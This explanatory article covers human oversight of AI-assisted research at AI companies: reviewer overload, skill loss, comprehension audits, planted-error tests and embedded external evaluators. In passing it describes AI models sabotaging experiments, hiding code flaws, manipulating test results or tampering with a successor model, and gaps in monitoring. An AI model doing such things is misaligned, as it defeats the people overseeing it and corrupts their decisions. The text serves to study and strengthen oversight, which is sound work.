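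A developer can test for this by measuring the detection rate separately for each model, on outputs whose errors are known. It can also choose help that leaves people's judgement intact. Shi and colleagues recommend giving people evidence without the AI's verdict, because an earlier study of fact-checking found that people who saw only search results and evidence were better at knowing when to rely on the AI. They also suggest asking people for their own answer before showing them advice, which would let a developer see how often the advice changes a right answer to a wrong one.

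## Rules that keep people responsible for the decision

People at OpenAI and Anthropic still decide whether to release a model, although AI now does much of the work that leads up to the decision. A company can require a person to approve every important change and every release. This rule is easy to enforce because each approval leaves a record, but the record doesn't show whether the approver had read the work or would have recognised a mistake in it.

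### More work than anyone can read

Suppose a reviewer has time to read 4,000 lines of code a week and catches 70% of the errors in them. If there is one error per 100 lines, those 4,000 lines contain 40 errors, of which the reviewer catches 28 and misses 12. The team then starts using AI and writes 12,000 lines a week at the same error rate. The reviewer still reads 4,000 lines, approves the rest unread, and now misses 92 of the 120 errors. Although a person still approves every line, output has tripled and missed errors have risen almost eightfold.

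Something like this seems to be happening in public software projects. In *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026) studied 2,135 projects from 224 organisations that develop AI. They compared early 2024, before AI agents that write code were common, with October 2025 to June 2026. In the later period, the median regular contributor submitted 183% more code. Somebody other than the author still reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of the earlier rate on those changes, and to 36% of that rate on changes with traces of AI. A manager who checked only whether somebody had reviewed each change would have missed this drop.

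The reviewers may not have been doing less. Projects accepted about 2.7 times as much code from the median regular contributor. If the comment rates apply to the same code, the total number of comments stayed level or rose by about a quarter, but was spread over far more code.

People were least likely to review changes from 42 accounts that submit changes in bulk, which the researchers analysed separately. People reviewed about half of these accounts' changes in early 2024, but fewer than 30% by early 2026. The fall was smaller in projects that were active throughout. Over the whole period, the accounts' share of accepted changes rose from 4.7% to 15.2%.

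Comments per line measure reviewers' attention only indirectly. Reviewers may comment less because the code is better, or because AI writes long stretches of routine code that need no comment. The researchers could detect AI only where it left a trace, so they probably counted some changes made with AI as free of it. Public projects may also differ from the private code of AI companies, which don't publish comparable figures. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, quoted by Bodkin and colleagues, has written that he barely looks at raw code any more.

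### Reviewers who get less practice

A company could hire more reviewers, but they would need the skill to find mistakes. In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge argued that the more an automated system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is doing, so they are least prepared when they most need to step in. She called this an irony of automation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies her argument to people who supervise AI agents.

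Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested whether people who use AI on unfamiliar work learn enough to check it. They recruited 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a package of ready-made code for running several tasks at once, and gave them up to 35 minutes to complete two short coding tasks with it. A randomly chosen half could use an AI assistant that was able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz, without AI, on finding errors, reading code and explaining the concepts.

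The programmers with AI took about 23 minutes and the others about 25, a difference small enough to be chance. Anthropic, where the researchers did the work, reports that the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The gap in the paper itself is 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The groups differed most on finding errors, which is the skill a reviewer needs.

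The way people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four who had it write all the code averaged 39%, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% and took less than three minutes longer. These groups are tiny. People also chose how to use the assistant, so the more curious programmers may have learned more regardless of the method.

The experiment is good evidence that people learn less from unfamiliar work when AI does it for them. It lasted about an hour, though, so it can't show whether experienced reviewers lose their skill over years. Mitchell and colleagues cite other studies that found such losses, but their paper is an argument and has no new data.

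Mitchell and colleagues also describe how tired reviewers could affect the next model. If reviewers approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and a developer trains on those approvals, the training rewards work that discourages careful reading. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a possibility, but it would work in the same way as the thumbs-up signal that OpenAI added to GPT-4o.

Critics may reply that people will learn how far to trust AI agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, while an agent takes actions and asks the person to authorise them. They also doubt that people will have time to adapt while the agents keep improving. Nobody has followed reviewers for long enough to know whether they adapt.

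### Questioning the people who approved the work

Bodkin and colleagues propose testing people's understanding directly and pausing work that nobody understands. In their comprehension audit, auditors would question the people responsible for a piece of research or engineering. The auditors would ideally come from an outside organisation with long-term access to the company.

The auditors begin by choosing a contribution, meaning a piece of work that changes the company's products or beliefs, such as a new training dataset, a change to the training method, or an experiment with its conclusions. A contribution may consist of hundreds of code changes. The auditors pick some contributions at random and others because of a warning sign, such as a team whose output has tripled while its reviewers comment less. They study the contribution without telling the team, then call a meeting at short notice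 so that nobody has time to cram.

The meeting lasts up to about 90 minutes and resembles the oral examination for a doctorate. The team explains what the contribution does, why they designed it that way and how it can fail. They may use AI to find and display files, but not to analyse them or to answer questions. They must also say if they learned something only after approving the work. The depth of understanding that the auditors expect depends on the subject:

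| Depth | Subjects |
|---|---|
| Deep understanding | Design, how the software behaves, how and why the team made its decisions |
| Familiarity | Main findings, analysis of the results |
| Limited | The model's internal workings, root causes of its behaviour |

The last row addresses the objection that nobody fully understands a large language model. Staff have to know what they built and did, but not why the trained model behaves as it does. No single person has to know everything, as long as somebody on the team can answer for each important aspect.

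The auditors then grade the contribution as a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for filling the gaps, or a failure. After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the contribution, including internal releases, until the team shows that it understands the work. If a unit fails repeatedly, it loses its authority to release anything and must withdraw the affected releases. Teams can appeal to a review board, but the pause stays in force during the appeal. The company must not punish individuals for a failure, so that they have less reason to hide what they don't know.

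Bodkin and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional case, which Claude Fable drafted and they edited. A team has a program that trains many versions of a model, scores each on accuracy and safety, and automatically passes the best one to other teams. The team lead tells the auditor that the program ignores training runs that stopped early. A colleague then opens the code and finds that it fills in the missing scores with the median of the completed runs. A version that crashed before its safety test could come first with a filled-in safety score. Nobody at the meeting knows whether this has happened. The team fails the audit, although it explained the overall design well and people had reviewed every change.

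A company can learn that it has a problem by auditing a small random sample of its contributions. If a tenth of them would fail an audit and auditors choose 22 at random, the chance of finding at least one failure is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. But among 1,000 contributions, about 100 would fail, and the auditors would find only about two of them. The audits might prevent more failures than they find, because people who expect questions about their work have a reason to read it. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people checked more carefully when they felt accountable for their decisions.

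### Cost, competition and the auditors' own knowledge

The meetings take fairly little time. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a three-month pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of staff time, plus the time to set up access and train the auditors. A company loses more when a team fails an audit and has to stop, because pausing a release may let competitors that don't audit gain ground. That gives the company a reason to lower the standard. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge this and consider a legal requirement on all competing companies the strongest remedy.

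Auditors may also understand no more than the staff they question. If they recognise only half of the failures, the chance that 22 audits find at least one drops from 90% to 68%. The proposal calls for auditors as expert as the staff and, in a pilot, would give them about two weeks to learn the company's systems. Few people outside the companies have that expertise, and those who do may depend on the companies for income or access.

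Auditors may use AI to prepare, but if the auditor and the team both learned how a program works from the same model's summary, they could make the same mistake. The researchers want two auditors to grade each meeting separately and agree at least 90% of the time, but auditors who share a mistake would also agree. It is safer to ask to see the code, as the auditor in the fictional case did.

Bodkin and colleagues say they have no real-world experience with these audits yet. Their proposed pilot wouldn't stop any work. If it found no gaps, it couldn't show whether the staff understood their work well or the auditors were asking poor questions.

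### Understanding a change without knowing whether it helped

A team can understand its work and still be wrong about whether the new model is better. In the second fictional case, a team has written up the test results for a model that is nearly ready for release. One benchmark score had swung by six points, so an engineer ran the test again, got a result in the usual range and reported that one. The engineer admits there was no justification for leaving out the first result. The team passes, with advice to be more rigorous, because the engineer knew what had been done and could reason about the flaw. Bodkin and colleagues want a failure to mean only that people no longer understand their work, and think punishing poor scientific judgement would encourage staff to hide problems.

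This makes sense for their purpose, but it allows an error that can decide a comparison between a successor and its predecessor. Suppose a test result varies by chance with a standard deviation of 3 points, and a team repeats the test whenever the first result is below the model's true score. Half of the first results are above the true score, by 2.4 points on average, and the team keeps those. It replaces the others with new results, which on average equal the true score. The reported score is therefore 1.2 points too high on average. If the team didn't repeat the predecessor's tests in the same way, the successor could look better without being better.

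A comprehension audit can show that people know how they compared two models, but someone still has to repeat the comparison or check it against the ground truth to find out whether it was right.

### Testing the reviewers

While an audit examines one piece of work, other proposals test whether people can still do the checking. In *Position*, Lin, Ge and colleagues (2026) warn that people's results with AI can improve while their understanding gets worse. They argue that oversight is meaningless below a minimum level of understanding, and propose regularly testing people without AI to see whether they are still above it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that reviewers do some of their usual work without AI to keep their skills.

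Checks that people must do without AI need supervision. In an early pilot by Shen and Tamkin, 35% of the participants who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25% still did after stricter warnings. The cheating stopped only when the researchers switched to another recruitment platform and watched screen recordings. Staff whose jobs depend on the result might have more reason to cheat than these paid volunteers did.

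Nobody knows how high a reviewer's quiz score needs to be, either. A reviewer who gets 60% might catch most of the errors that matter or very few. Companies could test this more directly by planting errors in AI-written work and counting how many the reviewer catches. Mitchell and colleagues suggest giving reviewers who miss planted errors a break, a different task or more training. They warn that this testing is a form of workplace surveillance, which managers could misuse in performance reviews.

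Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose a similar test of a company's whole oversight system. Researchers would build a sealed-off copy of the company's research environment and instruct an AI to sabotage experiments, hide flaws in code or manipulate test results. They would then report the share of attempts that the company's oversight caught. The test measures the company's defences, not how often a model would try these things without being instructed to.

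Planted errors can also help estimate how many real ones remain. Suppose researchers plant 20 errors, and reviewers find 15 of them along with 30 real errors. If reviewers catch real errors at the same 75% rate, there were 40 real errors in total, and 10 remain. If they catch only half because real errors are harder to find, there were 60, and 30 remain. The estimate depends on planting errors as subtle as the real ones, which gets harder when a model makes mistakes that people wouldn't think of.

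Companies could also learn from errors that got past review. Chan and colleagues suggest randomly sampling AI-written code, analyses and training logs, and recording who reviewed each item, how much AI helped, what defects people found later and how serious they were. If people found a growing share of defects only after approval, that would suggest review was falling behind.

Recent work looks better in such records because its defects have had less time to appear. Suppose that 10% of changes have a defect, and that people find a fifth of the defects within a month and four-fifths within six months. The records will then show defects in 2% of one-month-old changes and 8% of six-month-old changes, even though the quality is the same. A company therefore has to compare work at the same age. Some defects may never be found, especially in research conclusions, on which experts can disagree.

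These checks cover the work before a release. For the decision itself, Chan and colleagues would ask the people who made it what part AI played, such as whether it drafted the memo or whether they adopted its recommendation largely unchanged. People may understate AI's role to protect their reputation, but their answers would at least show where AI had mostly made a decision that was officially a human's. The researchers presented all of these measures as work that companies still had to do.

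### Evaluators inside the companies

A company that runs these tests on itself has an interest in the results. In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same.

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case for embedding outside testers in AI companies. Outside testers used to receive a finished model shortly before its release. By then, the company might have been using it internally for months, and the model could already have done harm there, for example by tampering with its successor. Safety also depends on whether the company's monitors cover every use of the model, which outsiders can't learn by testing the model alone. Apollo does embedded testing itself, so it has an interest in the matter.

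Anthropic has since named Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Then, on 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations, including METR and Apollo. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access Altman had promised.

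Evaluators also need the freedom to publish what they find. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it had worked with before decide what to publish, but that it reserves the right to approve reports from new ones. This should give METR more freedom than its earlier agreement with Anthropic, which allowed the company to veto its review. OpenAI said that it removes confidential information and lets evaluators disclose major redactions.

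Financial ties between evaluators and AI companies are another concern. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic pays Accenture for the evaluation and already runs a joint business group with it. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant business with the company it assesses. Anthropic has discussed pilots in which non-profits would use their own funding. This would remove one conflict of interest, but Anthropic would still choose who gets access.

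The evaluators' conclusions also have to affect what the company does. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that the arrangement may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. An evaluator who can only report may foresee a bad release and be unable to stop it. Comprehension audits are meant to stop work, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company's commitment includes testing whether staff understand what they build.

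In late September, the leaders of the large AI companies also signed an accord at the White House. According to Anthropic, the companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill this pledge, which Mowshowitz considers plausible. The accord is voluntary, so a company could end the arrangement if it found it inconvenient.

Illinois has gone further with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act of 2026, which provides for annual audits. A law is harder to abandon than a pledge, but at the 2026 pace of releases, each audit would cover about a dozen models that were already out. Auditors could still find failing procedures in time for the next model. Bodkin and colleagues, who cite the act, know of no published system of checks for leading AI developers that requires staff to show they understand their work before development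 continues.
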